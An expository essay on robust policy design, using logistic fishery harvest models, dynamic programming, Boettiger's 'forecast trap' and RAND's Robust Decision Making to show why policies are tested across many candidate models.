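# Robust policy design as sensitivity analysis: acceptable performance across many candidate models

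## Policies, models and the problem of setting a catch

Decision theorists and resource managers both use "policy" to mean a rule for choosing an action based on what has been observed. Analysts can choose a policy in two broad ways. They can write down a model of the system, define a good result, and compute the policy that does best. Or they can run a proposed policy through many models and see how many give acceptable results. A policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of models is called robust. Fisheries scientists have tested policies in the second way since the 1980s, and a fishery provides a fairly simple illustration of these terms.

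Suppose the manager of a fish stock receives an estimate of its size each year and then sets the total allowable catch (TAC), the limit on how much the fleet may take that season. Nobody knows very well how fast the stock grows. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) works through a problem of this kind. The state of the system is the amount of fish, usually measured by total weight (biomass), and the action is the TAC. The objective is whatever the manager wants, stated precisely enough to compute. "Avoid overfishing" is too vague. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues) suggests one way to make it precise: the chance that the stock drops below 20% of its unfished level should not exceed 5% in any year.

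Between 1998 and 2012, US managers set the catch of Pacific sardine with a short formula, which Punt and colleagues reproduce. They subtracted 150,000 tonnes from the estimated biomass of fish aged one year and older. They multiplied the remainder by a fraction between 5% and 15%, which depended on sea temperature, and then by 0.87, the average share of the stock in US waters. They capped the result at 200,000 tonnes. With a biomass of 500,000 tonnes and a fraction of 10%, the catch is about 30,000 tonnes; with a biomass below 150,000 tonnes, it is zero. The policy is the whole formula, and the 30,000 tonnes is the action it yields in one year.

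Boettiger defines a model as any set of equations or code that can produce a forecast, and counts each choice of parameter values as a separate model. Each plausible model is a candidate model. Simulating means running a model forward on a computer, with the policy determining the action each year. A policy that works in simulation may still fail at sea, as Boettiger points out, but one that fails even in simulation deserves more suspicion.

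### The logistic harvest model

The simplest useful model of a fished stock has one line:

x(t+1) = x(t) + r x(t)(1 − x(t)/K) − u x(t)

Here x(t) is the biomass in year t. K is the carrying capacity, the biomass at which an unfished stock stops growing. The intrinsic growth rate r is the yearly growth rate of a stock too small for crowding to matter. The harvest rate u is the share of the stock that the fleet takes each year, so the catch is u x(t). QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online lecture with code, uses r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes. With those numbers, a stock of 500 tonnes adds 125 tonnes in a year. A stock of 100 tonnes adds only 45 because there are few fish to breed, and a stock of 900 tonnes also adds only 45 because food and space are short.

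If the fleet takes the same share every year, the stock settles where growth exactly replaces the catch. Setting r x(1 − x/K) equal to u x and dividing by x gives the long-run stock:

x* = K(1 − u/r)

The long-run yearly catch is u times that:

Y(u) = uK(1 − u/r)

Raising u therefore gives the fleet a larger share of a smaller stock. At u = 0.1, the stock settles at 800 tonnes and the catch at 80 tonnes a year. At u = 0.25, the stock settles at 500 tonnes and the catch at 125. At u = 0.4, the stock settles at 200 tonnes and the catch is 80 again, so the fleet removes four times the share of the stock for the same weight of fish as at u = 0.1. Once u reaches r, the stock dies out. Plotted against u, the catch is a parabola that peaks at u = r/2, where the stock is K/2 and the catch is rK/4. Fisheries scientists call that catch the maximum sustainable yield.

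The form of a policy matters a good deal, even when everyone agrees on the model. A QuantEcon lecture compares two policies that both aim at the maximum sustainable yield, one taking a quarter of the stock each year and the other a fixed 125 tonnes. They bring in the same catch when there is no random variation. The lecture then adds moderate random variation to yearly growth and simulates 2,000 fisheries for 100 years under each policy. Under the fixed quota 68.5% of the fisheries collapse, compared with 0.0% under the constant share.

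The growth curve explains this result. The stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 125 tonnes a year. If a bad year pushes it below 500 tonnes, a fixed catch of 125 tonnes exceeds growth, so the stock shrinks and the gap widens the next year. Under the constant-share rule, the catch shrinks with the stock, which gives the stock room to recover. Finding this out took many runs of the two proposed rules, but it didn't require computing an optimal policy.

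### What the manager does not know

*Bioeconomic Models*, part of a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, lists many things that this kind of model leaves out. The model combines growth, death and the arrival of young fish into one term. It assumes that carrying capacity never changes, that other species have no effect, and that the stock responds at once to any change in fishing. A manager who relies on the model can be wrong in at least three ways.

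One source of uncertainty is chance. Even if the equation and the values of r and K are right, growth varies from year to year with water temperature, food and predators. A modeller can represent this variation with a random term in the equation. The manager then knows the odds of different growth rates, but not what next year's growth will be.

Scientists also have to estimate the parameters r and K from patchy data, and the errors can be serious. A harvest rate of 0.25 gives the maximum sustainable yield if r is 0.5. If r is really 0.2, the same rate removes fish faster than the stock can replace them at any size, and the stock dies out.

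The equation itself may also be wrong. The Peruvian anchovy fishery was the largest in the world in the early 1970s, but according to QuantEcon, the sustainable-yield calculations behind its management left out El Niño, the periodic warming that disrupts the cold currents the anchovy depend on. When a strong El Niño came in 1972–73, the stock, already heavily fished, collapsed. A better estimate of r would not have corrected this omission. The sardine formula had a similar but milder problem. Its temperature term relied on readings from a single pier in La Jolla, California, and a 2013 workshop concluded that those readings no longer followed the trends in most other measures of offshore temperature. Punt and colleagues describe other structural questions a manager may face, such as how many separate breeding stocks live in the area.

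Hill, Watters and colleagues (2007) observe that fisheries scientists habitually allow for uncertainty in a model's parameters but often neglect uncertainty in its structure. This seems natural, since standard statistical methods provide an error bar for r but nothing comparable for a process that nobody thought to include.

Punt and colleagues add two sources of error that come from management rather than from the fish. First, the yearly stock estimate can be wrong. Overoptimistic estimates of Newfoundland cod helped keep the fleet fishing until the stock had fallen by more than 90% and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Second, the fleet may not keep to the TAC.

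Under Boettiger's definition, the distinction between parameters and structure matters little. A logistic model with r = 0.3 and one with r = 0.5 are two candidate models, and so are a one-stock model and a two-stock model. Chance variation is part of each model.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists sort problems by how much the decision-maker knows about probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) starts from the best-known scheme, which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out in 1957. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or do not make sense. Chance variation with known odds is risk. Not knowing r can also count as risk, if the data are good enough to support a probability for each value.

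Fisheries scientists use the word "risk" in different ways. FAO's *Uncertainty and Risk* quotes an expert consultation that defined risk as "the probability of something bad happening", and notes that in decision theory the term can also mean the average loss.

Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American policy research institute RAND, adds the case in which people do not know, or cannot agree, how to value the outcomes. A single fishery can have all of these problems. Two biologists may disagree about whether there is one stock or two, with no data to establish the probabilities, while the fleet and the conservation groups disagree about how much catch a safer stock is worth. Deep uncertainty is a matter of degree, and the manager of a stock that scientists have surveyed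 well for decades may mostly face ordinary risk.

### Two ways to choose a harvest rate

In the logistic model, suppose the manager knows that K = 1,000 tonnes but only that r might be 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2.

A manager who derives the policy from a model takes the best estimate, say r = 0.5, and computes the best constant harvest rate, 0.25. Real problems are harder because the manager can change the action every year and must consider its effect on all later years. The usual algorithm is then stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from future values. RAND calls this general approach "predict-then-act".

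A manager who tests policies starts from a list of harvest rates that somebody has put forward and tries each one in all three models. Before looking at the results, the manager sets minimum standards: a long-run catch of at least 35 tonnes a year, say, and a stock of at least 200 tonnes. Acceptable performance means meeting every one of them. The long-run results for two rates are these:

| True r | Best attainable catch (tonnes) | Stock and catch at u = 0.25 | Stock and catch at u = 0.15 |
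|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 500 and 125 | 700 and 105 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 167 and 42 | 500 and 75 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 and 0 | 250 and 37.5 |

The rate of 0.25 gives the best possible result in the first model but fails the standards in the other two. The rate of 0.15 yields 20 tonnes a year less in the first model but meets the standards in all three. Those 20 tonnes a year are its regret in the first model, which is the gap between its result and the best possible result.

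Optimisation can also take in all three models by giving each a weight. With equal weights, the constant rate with the highest average long-run catch is about 0.145, which is practically the same answer as testing gives. The two methods need different inputs from the manager, none of which the logistic equation provides. Optimisation needs a weight for each value of r, and testing needs the 35-tonne and 200-tonne figures.

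### Where the two ways come from

Both have roots in mid-century work on choice. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule of picking the option whose worst result is least bad. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Economists and ecologists applied optimisation to harvesting in the 1970s. Boettiger cites Colin Clark's 1973 paper on profit maximisation and extinction, William Reed's 1979 paper on how much of a stock to leave in the sea, and Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn's 1978 review of adaptive management, in which managers learn about a system by comparing their forecasts with what happens. Simulation testing came next. Punt and colleagues trace its first use in choosing a real fishery's rules to South African anchovy, on which Bergh and Butterworth published in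 1987. The International Whaling Commission took it up in the late 1980s, and the practice later became known as management strategy evaluation. At RAND, Steven Bankes was working on a similar problem in military simulations. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), he argued that when nobody can validate a model by experiment, running it gives information about the model rather than a prediction about the world, so analysts should look at many plausible models. He called such runs computational experiments. His *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) brought the idea to operations researchers. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how RAND built its Robust Decision Making method on it around the turn of the millennium.

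### Boettiger's claim

*The Forecast Trap* mainly argues that the model with the better forecasts can lead to the worse policy. Near the end, Boettiger discusses an alternative for managers, noting that robust design in practice may aim at acceptable performance across the widest possible array of candidate models. Boettiger describes this approach as "more like a sensitivity analysis of utility with respect to underlying assumptions" than like optimisation. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and sensitivity analysis examines how a result changes when its assumptions are varied. The approach is also computationally much simpler, so researchers can try a policy on simulations that are too complex for calculating the optimal policy.

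This claim concerns both what kind of activity testing is and how demanding it is. Boettiger spends only three sentences on it, and other passages in the same paper partly conflict with it. Boettiger acknowledges in one that many formal treatments of robustness are still optimisation with a different utility function, such as one that minimises regret. An earlier passage describes choosing from a short list of ready-made policies as a shortcut that is often necessary for complex models but leaves additional room for error, because a poor result may come from the list rather than the model.

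## An optimal policy is optimal for the model it came from

A harvest rate of 0.25 is the best constant rate for a stock with r = 0.5, and it wipes out a stock with r = 0.2. Every optimal policy depends on a model in this way, because the definition refers to one. Suppose a policy π gives a catch h for every stock size x, and R(x, h) is the utility of taking that catch from that stock. The discount factor δ is a number slightly below 1 that makes next year's fish count for a little less than this year's. The value of π under a model M is then

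J_M(π) = E_M[R(x₀, h₀) + δR(x₁, h₁) + δ²R(x₂, h₂) + …]

E_M is the average over all the futures that M can generate, weighted by their probabilities under M. The optimal policy for M is the one with the highest J_M. The manager wants the policy with the highest value under the true process, but nobody knows that process well enough to put it into the formula.

### One step of dynamic programming

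Stochastic dynamic programming relies on the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, write it for a fishery in this form:

V(x, t) = max over h of {R(x, h) + δ E[V(X(t+1), t+1)]}

V(x, t) is the value of a stock of size x in year t, managed as well as possible from then on. It equals this year's utility plus the discounted average value of next year's stock, with the catch h chosen to maximize that sum.

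Take the logistic stock with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes, let δ be 0.95, and count each tonne caught as one unit of utility. The fleet now fishes before the stock grows, so if it leaves s tonnes in the sea, next year's stock averages f(s) = s + 0.5s(1 − s/1,000). In the final year, fish left in the sea add nothing to the total, so the best catch is everything and V(x, T) = x. One year earlier, a manager with 600 tonnes can compare these catches:

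| Catch now | Left in the sea | Average stock next year | Its discounted value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 720 | 684 | 684 |
| 100 | 500 | 625 | 594 | 694 |
| 150 | 450 | 574 | 545 | 695 |
| 200 | 400 | 520 | 494 | 694 |
| 300 | 300 | 405 | 385 | 685 |

The exact best catch is about 153 tonnes, which leaves 447. The algorithm makes the same comparison for every other stock size and stores the best catch and total for each. Then it moves back another year and repeats the process, using the stored totals in place of the final year's values. If growth is random, the only difference is that the algorithm averages the values of next year's possible stocks, weighting each by its probability. After enough steps the best catches stop changing, and these catches, one for each stock size, are the optimal policy.

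### Fishing down to a fixed stock size

With 800 tonnes instead of 600, the best catch is 353 tonnes, which again leaves 447. One more tonne left in the sea costs a tonne of catch now and adds f′(s) tonnes next year, where f′ is the slope of f. The manager should therefore stop fishing when

δ f′(s) = 1

The current stock does not appear in this condition. Fisheries scientists call the fish left after the harvest the escapement, and Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, proved that the best policy in a simple fishery keeps it constant even when growth is random. The fleet takes everything above a fixed stock size and stays in port when the stock is below it. Without discounting, the target is the size at which the stock grows fastest, 500 tonnes in this example. (Boettiger prints the condition as f(x) = x/δ, apparently by mistake, since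 without discounting that formula gives the carrying capacity.)

In Reed's model, the manager knows the exact size of the stock each year, sells fish at a constant price and faces random shocks that multiply growth. The shocks must also be too small to push the stock below the target between harvests. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (Hening, 2019) extended the result to a more general kind of random variation, under certain conditions.

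Changing the model's assumptions can change the optimal policy. *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (Sethi, Costello and colleagues, 2004) added errors in measuring the stock and in carrying out the quota. When measurement error was large, the best escapement rose with the measured stock instead of staying constant. The optimal policy brought 42% more profit and a 56% lower risk of extinction than the best constant-escapement policy. In *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* (2026), a tighter limit on how fast the fleet can fish lowered the stock size at which fishing should begin. This sensitivity matters in practice because standard harvest rules come from solutions for fairly simple dynamics, and managers often apply them to more complicated stocks (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024).

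### A good forecast and a poor policy

It would be natural to deal with this dependence by picking the model that forecasts best. Boettiger tested that idea in two simulated fisheries.

One of them has five species: striped bass, cormorants, and three competing species of river herring that both the bass and the cormorants eat. The manager can count the bass and the cormorants but not the herring, and must choose one fixed level of fishing effort for bass and another for herring. The utility function gives half its weight to conserving cormorants and a quarter each to the bass and herring harvests.

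The manager has two simplified models that both fit the limited historical data. Model A treats the three herring species as one but otherwise stays close to the real food web. Its herring growth rates are less accurate because nobody counts herring. Model B also merges the herring species, omits that bass eat them, and oversimplifies the link between herring and cormorants.

Model A forecasts both bass and cormorants accurately well into the future. Model B predicts too many bass and too few cormorants, and the actual numbers fall well outside its predicted range. Yet the policy computed from model A achieves only 38% of the highest attainable utility, while model B's policy achieves nearly all of it. Under model A's policy the populations decline steadily, just as model A predicts, so the manager has no obvious reason to doubt that this is the best available outcome. Boettiger calls this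 the forecast trap.

### Learning that makes things worse

The other fishery has a single stock, which makes the cause easier to see. The manager observes the stock every year, sets a catch, and wants the largest discounted total catch, with δ = 0.99. A Boettiger manuscript from September 2021 gives the equations. Two logistic models are available, a fast one with r = 2 and K = 16 and a slow one with r = 0.5 and K = 10. In the true process, which isn't logistic, a stock of Y left in the sea grows by 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10) on average.

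Boettiger scored the two models' one-year forecasts in 100 simulations of 100 years each, using a strictly proper score, meaning that no forecast can score better on average than the true probabilities. The slow model scored much better, both with and without fishing. Overfitting cannot explain this, because neither model had been fitted to the observations used to test it. But the slow model's optimal policy led to a smaller stock and lower returns than the fast model's policy, which was practically the same as the true optimum.

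Boettiger then let the manager use both models and learn through passive adaptive management. The manager gives each model a probability, computes the best policy for the weighted mixture, compares the forecasts with next year's stock, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed stock. The manager started with 99% belief in the fast model, and a single observation reversed this. If the manager leaves 8 units in the sea, for example, the fast model predicts about 16 the next year, give or take 5%, while the true process gives about 9.6. Such an observation is so improbable under the fast model that it outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 in that model's favour.

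The manager therefore switched to the slow model and overfished. With 42 logistic models covering a wide range of r and K, learning again quickly ruled out the fast model, spread the probability over several others, and lowered both catches and stock.

The size of these losses is unclear from the text. With two models, Boettiger gives the learning manager's net present value as −58% of what the fast model alone would have earned, and with 42 models as −32%. Since a total catch cannot be negative, the numbers could be either losses or shares of the value kept. The caption to the accompanying graph describes the results with 42 models as slightly better than with two, which fits only if the numbers are losses of 58% and 32%. The 2021 manuscript instead reports that the two-model manager keeps 31%, a loss of 69%. The equations imply a long-run catch about 62% lower under the slow model's policy,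 so a loss of roughly this size is plausible for two models, though the exact figure is uncertain.

The value of information is the expected utility with some information minus the expected utility without it. Here it is negative, which is possible because Boettiger calculates the expectation under a process to which the manager gave no probability. The standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it correctly, is for expectations calculated with the decision-maker's own probabilities.

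The comparison also depends on a lucky initial belief. The manager who refuses to learn does well only because Boettiger put 99% of the initial belief on the model with the right policy, and a real manager would have had no grounds for that. If the 99% had gone to the slow model, learning would have caused almost no loss. Boettiger says the manager does better without learning because the policy reflects greater uncertainty and is therefore more robust. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a manager who is 99% sure of one model.

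### Why the better forecaster has the worse policy

A manager choosing a target stock needs to know where growth is highest. The equations give these average growth figures for the two targets in question:

| Stock left in the sea | True growth | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.88 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 8.00 | 0.80 |

The fast model overstates growth by a factor of about five at 8 units and eleven at 5 units, so its forecasts are badly wrong. But its growth curve peaks at 8, as the true one does, so the manager aims for the right stock. The slow model's growth estimates are much closer at both stock levels, but its curve peaks at 5 instead of 8. The true stock grows less than half as fast at 5 as it does at 8.

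Adding more logistic models cannot correct this, because logistic growth always peaks at half the carrying capacity. The true stock stops growing at 10 and grows fastest at 8, so no logistic curve can match both points. Models with a carrying capacity near 10 fit observations of the stock better, but their growth peaks near 5.

Judging by the manuscript's numbers, a manager in this trap who kept a record of the prediction errors would probably notice a problem within a few years. Boettiger writes that the manager would see little sign of error, since future stocks and catches match the slow model's predictions. But the slow model predicts that a manager who leaves 5 units can catch 1.25 units a year, and the actual catch is about half that. Any one year's shortfall is within the normal range of error, but nearly all the errors have the same sign. With only logistic models to choose from,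 though, noticing the problem would not reveal the right target.

The manuscript says the trap requires that a wrong model share the true optimal policy and that the true process be missing from the candidates. The first condition is stricter than necessary, since a wrong model with a nearly optimal policy, such as model B, is enough. The second is essential because, if the true process were a candidate, it would score best on average, enough informative data would shift belief towards it, and its optimal policy would be the best one by definition.

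### What optimisation can do about it

One response for someone who prefers to compute policies is to average over the models instead of trusting any single one. Boettiger and colleagues show how to do this in the Bellman equation by taking the average on the right-hand side over the possible parameter values and growth curves as well as over random variation. This gives one policy for the whole mixture, which can differ from the best policy for every one of the individual models.

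Averaging works surprisingly well in the single-stock fishery if the weights stay fixed. With half the weight on each model and no discounting, the best target is about 7.1 units, which gives a true long-run catch of about 91% of the maximum. Growth in the fast model changes so steeply with stock size that this model dominates the average. The benefit disappears once the manager updates the weights, because the data then rule out the fast model. Averaging corrects overconfidence in one estimate, but it cannot supply a growth curve that is missing from all the models.

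The weights also involve judgement. Ecologists often calculate them from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Link and Barker (2006) argue that using such weights for prediction means treating them as probabilities that each model is right, which implies a set of prior probabilities. They recommend choosing those priors openly. People left to themselves may not average at all. In the experiments reported in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants most commonly gave full weight to the model that fitted the data best.

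Widening the set of candidate models helps if the new models differ in the feature that matters. Expanding the set from two logistic models to 42 reduced the loss from 58% to 32%. Adding a single model whose peak could move independently of its carrying capacity might have eliminated the loss, but the manager would have had to think of that model first.

A Gaussian process is a flexible statistical model that doesn't require choosing a formula in advance. It is a probability distribution over whole curves. The likely curves stay close together near the data and spread out far from it, so predictions are less certain where nobody has observed the stock. Boettiger and colleagues used a Gaussian process in a dynamic programming algorithm and tested it on a simulated stock with a tipping point, a size below which the population dies out. They had 40 years of data, all from above the tipping point,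 and compared the Gaussian process with three conventional equations: the true equation with estimated parameters, a different equation with a tipping point, and the Ricker model, a standard equation with no tipping point.

All the models fitted the data closely. The true equation ranked last on three standard selection scores, including AIC, because the data showed no sign of the feature that justified its extra parameter. Each policy was then used to manage 100 simulated fisheries. The Ricker policy consistently pushed the stock past the tipping point, causing it to collapse. The true equation with estimated parameters led to too little fishing. The Gaussian process policy came close to the best possible value, and did so again in 96 further scenarios with different parameters and amounts of random variation.

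This is strong evidence that optimisation can cope with an unknown growth curve for a single stock. Far from the data, however, a Gaussian process reverts to its prior, so the analyst's initial choices can decide the policy in the region that worries the manager. Boettiger accepts in a footnote to the 2021 manuscript that a Gaussian process with enough data from enough stock sizes would escape the forecast trap, but adds that mathematical models do not cover real ecosystems so easily. Dynamic programming also becomes computationally demanding as the number of species grows.

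The manager can also get better data by experimenting. In the single-stock fishery, cutting the catch until the stock rose from 5 to 8 units would more than double its growth, while the slow model predicts that growth would fall by about a third. That result would show that the slow model is wrong and help the manager find a better target. But the manager would give up several years of catch, and Boettiger warns that such exploration isn't always a good idea.

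### How common the trap may be

Boettiger says that no collection of examples can establish how often the trap occurs, but expects it to be more common in complex systems that managers can only partly observe, because many different models can then match the same data. Restrictions on what managers may do also leave fewer policies to choose from, so more models share the best one. Boettiger adds that even complicated ecosystems can have simple optimal policies, citing proofs by Hening, among others. Hening's work supports this less than the citation suggests, because the proof that a fixed threshold is best covers only one species, and for predator and prey Hening compared only policies that take a constant share of each. The best of these either fished the predator to extinction or left the prey alone, depending on prices and on how strongly the species affect each other. A simpler model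 would have the same best policy only if it got those details right.

*Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) fitted models to records from 110 small laboratory ecosystems of three to five species. For each ecosystem, many very different parameter sets fitted equally well but gave conflicting predictions of how the species would respond to management. This supports Boettiger's explanation, but the study doesn't show the trap itself because the models also forecast poorly. A rejoinder, *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, argues that some ecosystem models have passed formal independent review and already help set catch limits, for example for forage fish on the US Atlantic coast. Passing review shows that experts found a model credible, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the policies it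 leads to.

In other cases, learning from new data can improve a policy. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared harvest rules for three stocks whose ability to produce young fish changes over time. Rules that adapted to the change kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and raised catches when conditions improved. The new data concerned productivity itself, which determines how much the fleet can safely take.

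## Testing a fixed policy across models as a sensitivity analysis

An analyst can record the values of several policies under several models in a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each model. The entry J(π, M) is the value of policy π if model M is right. To test a policy, the analyst fills in its row and compares the entries with a standard.

This example uses the logistic model with a carrying capacity K of 100 units and a growth rate r that could be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8. The policies are four constant harvest rates. Each entry below gives the long-run yearly catch, with the long-run stock in brackets.

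| Harvest rate u | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 (50) | 7.5 (75) | 8.75 (87.5) |
| 0.15 | 3.75 (25) | 9.38 (62.5) | 12.19 (81.3) |
| 0.20 | 0 (0) | 10 (50) | 15 (75) |
| 0.40 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 20 (50) |
| Best catch at any constant rate | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The manager wants a stock of at least 20 units and a catch of at least half the best possible in each model, so the minimum catches are 2.5, 5 and 10 units. A harvest rate of 0.10 fails only if the stock grows fast, because the catch is then 8.75 units instead of the required 10. A rate of 0.20 wipes out the stock if it grows slowly, and 0.40 wipes it out in two of the three models. Only 0.15 passes in all three, although it is optimal in none of them.

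Like 0.15, any rate u between about 0.117 and 0.16 is acceptable in all three models. The slow stock stays at 20 units or more only if u is at most 0.16. The fast stock yields at least 10 units only if 100u − 125u² is at least 10, which requires u to be at least about 0.117.

The same algebra shows how wrong the manager can be about r before a given rate u fails. The stock standard requires r to be at least 1.25u. The catch, as a share of the best catch, is 4(u/r)(1 − u/r), which stays above one half until r reaches about 6.83u. A rate of 0.15 is therefore acceptable for any r between about 0.19 and 1.02. If the highest plausible r were more than about five and a half times the lowest, no constant rate would be acceptable for every plausible r.

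### What varies and what stays fixed

Analysts use "sensitivity analysis" to mean several different exercises. One is to vary the assumptions and see how a forecast changes. For example, an unfished stock of 50 units would grow to 55, 60 or 70 units by next year under the three values of r. The manager can see from this range how uncertain the forecast is, but not how well any policy would perform.

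Another approach is to compute a new optimal policy for each assumed value of r. This gives harvest rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and catches of 5, 10 and 20 units. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, puts this exercise at the end of the "predict then act" sequence, in which analysts forecast the conditions, find the best decision and then test how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. Re-optimising shows that the best harvest rate depends heavily on r, but it can also make the fishery look safer than it is, because each catch comes from a different policy and a manager who doesn't know r can't tell which one to use.

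The analyst can also keep one policy and change only the model. A harvest rate of 0.20 then gives catches of 0, 10 and 15 units under the three models. Boettiger has this test in mind, because he describes how the utility of a given policy varies with the assumptions. Re-optimising finds the maximum of J(π, M) over all policies for each model M, while testing calculates J(π, M) for a single policy π under each model.

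A fixed policy can still lead to different actions. The sardine formula sets a different catch whenever the biomass or the sea temperature changes, and a policy may include instructions for re-estimating r every few years. The analyst keeps the whole rule, including any such instructions, the same across models.

### One input at a time, or all together

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst starts from a central case, changes one input, records the result and restores the input before changing the next. Suppose the policy is a harvest rate of 0.15, the central case is r = 0.4 and K = 100, and the lowest plausible values are r = 0.2 and K = 60. The long-run stock is 62.5 units in the central case, 25 if only r is low and 37.5 if only K is low, so the policy seems to meet the 20-unit standard. But if both are low, the stock is 15 units and the policy fails, which the analyst misses by changing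 only one input at a time.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their full ranges. Many global methods then divide the variation in the results among the inputs and their interactions, which shows, for example, that a low K matters much more when r is low too.

Testing a policy on every combination of model inputs is difficult because there are so many combinations. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, point out that N inputs with three possible values each produce 3^N cases. With 30 inputs that is about 200 trillion cases, whereas varying one input at a time takes 61 runs. They also show why the central case becomes a poor guide as the number of inputs grows. If 15 independent inputs are normally distributed, there is about a 50% chance that at least one lies more than two standard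 deviations from its mean.

Analysts therefore take a sample, often by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. The runs then cover each input's whole range evenly, but they can still miss a small region where several inputs take extreme values together.

### Exploratory modelling

Bankes's exploratory modelling relies on testing a fixed policy across many models. Lempert contrasts it with consolidative modelling, which combines everything known about a system into a single model that, once validated, can stand in for the real world. An exploratory model connects many sets of assumptions to their consequences without treating any one set as the best.

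A manager who relies on one model's forecast needs that model to be accurate, but a single plausible model in which a policy fails is enough to show that the policy could fail. A run of successes is weaker evidence, because the policy might fail in the next model. Boettiger (2012), in *robust control uncertainty reading notes*, similarly argues that it is safer to use small problems to find cases where a simple management rule fails than to generalise from a case where no failure was found.

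### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure that groups can use to make decisions with exploratory modelling. In the first step, framing, the group lists the things they can't control or don't know, the policies open to them, the outcomes they care about, and the models that connect these. For the fishery, the unknowns might be r, from 0.2 to 0.8, and K, from 60 to 140. The proposed policy is a constant harvest rate of 0.20, and the standards are the same as before.

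The analysts then simulate the policy for many combinations of r and K and store every result. If they sample both ranges evenly, the rate of 0.20 fails in about 9% of cases.

Next they look for what the failures have in common. This step is called scenario discovery, and its usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains every case. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, typically about 5% of the cases, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures inside. Repeating this many times produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes with increasing proportions of failures. The analyst picks one of them and describes it in words as a scenario.

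Lempert gives three measures for judging a box. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of cases inside it that are failures. Interpretability is higher when fewer variables are needed to describe it. In the fishery, the box "r below 0.25" has a coverage of about 82% and a density of about 91%. The wider box "r below 0.3" catches every failure, but its density is only about 55%. Neither box restricts K, so the manager can conclude that the main danger is a slow-growing stock and that more research on growth would help more than research on carrying capacity.

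The group can then revise the policy. Here the constant rate fails because the fleet keeps taking a fifth of the stock even when the stock can't replace that much. A constant-escapement rule with a target of 50 units left in the sea meets both standards for every r and K in the ranges. When K is 100, it also gives the best catch in all three columns of the table, because logistic growth then peaks at 50 units whatever r is. The group needed the compromise at 0.15 only because every policy on its list was a constant rate.

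After revising the policy, the group tests it again on new models that might expose its weaknesses. The escapement rule depends on an accurate yearly count, so a natural next test is a model with measurement errors like those Sethi and colleagues studied.

Lempert describes a 2016 transport plan by the regional planning agency in Sacramento, California, which aimed to meet goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. Analysts fitted a simple model to the agency's detailed travel model and simulated the plan under many possible futures. Using scenario discovery, they found that the plan's success depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of cars and on how strongly people's driving responds to economic growth and to the cost of driving. The agency controls none of these directly, but it can monitor them and prepare a response.

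### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000) applied these ideas before scenario discovery was developed. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, they asked when governments should add a subsidy for low-emission energy to a carbon tax. Under standard economic theory, the tax alone is preferable unless a market failure holds the new technology back. One such failure occurs when early buyers make the technology cheaper and better understood for everyone else but receive no reward.

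They built a simulation of many energy users who choose among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. The users differ in their preferences and their dislike of risk. They learn how well a technology works partly by asking others who have tried it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it.

The model had over 40 parameters, many of them barely known. Robalino and Lempert gave each a plausible range and required the model to reproduce the energy mix and emissions of 1995. They also ruled out futures in which a new technology went from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, faster than any energy technology had spread before. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines and alters promising candidates, found 1,611 sets of parameters that met these conditions. All of them reproduced the 1995 data, but the emissions they produced for later in the 21st century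 differed by more than a factor of ten.

The policies were a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. The tax began at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but it returned to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy covered 40% of the technology's cost. It ended permanently once low-emission technologies had half the market, or after 15 years if they had failed to reach 20%. These policies count as fixed because their rules are the same in every future, even though the tax and subsidy respond to events.

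Robalino and Lempert set the numbers in these rules by searching for the best tax and the best subsidy in a single model, with every parameter at its average value. They then tested those policies in other models. They report that early checks found that this shortcut had little effect. Still, the three policies they compare are all tuned to one future, and a subsidy tuned to a different one might have done better or worse.

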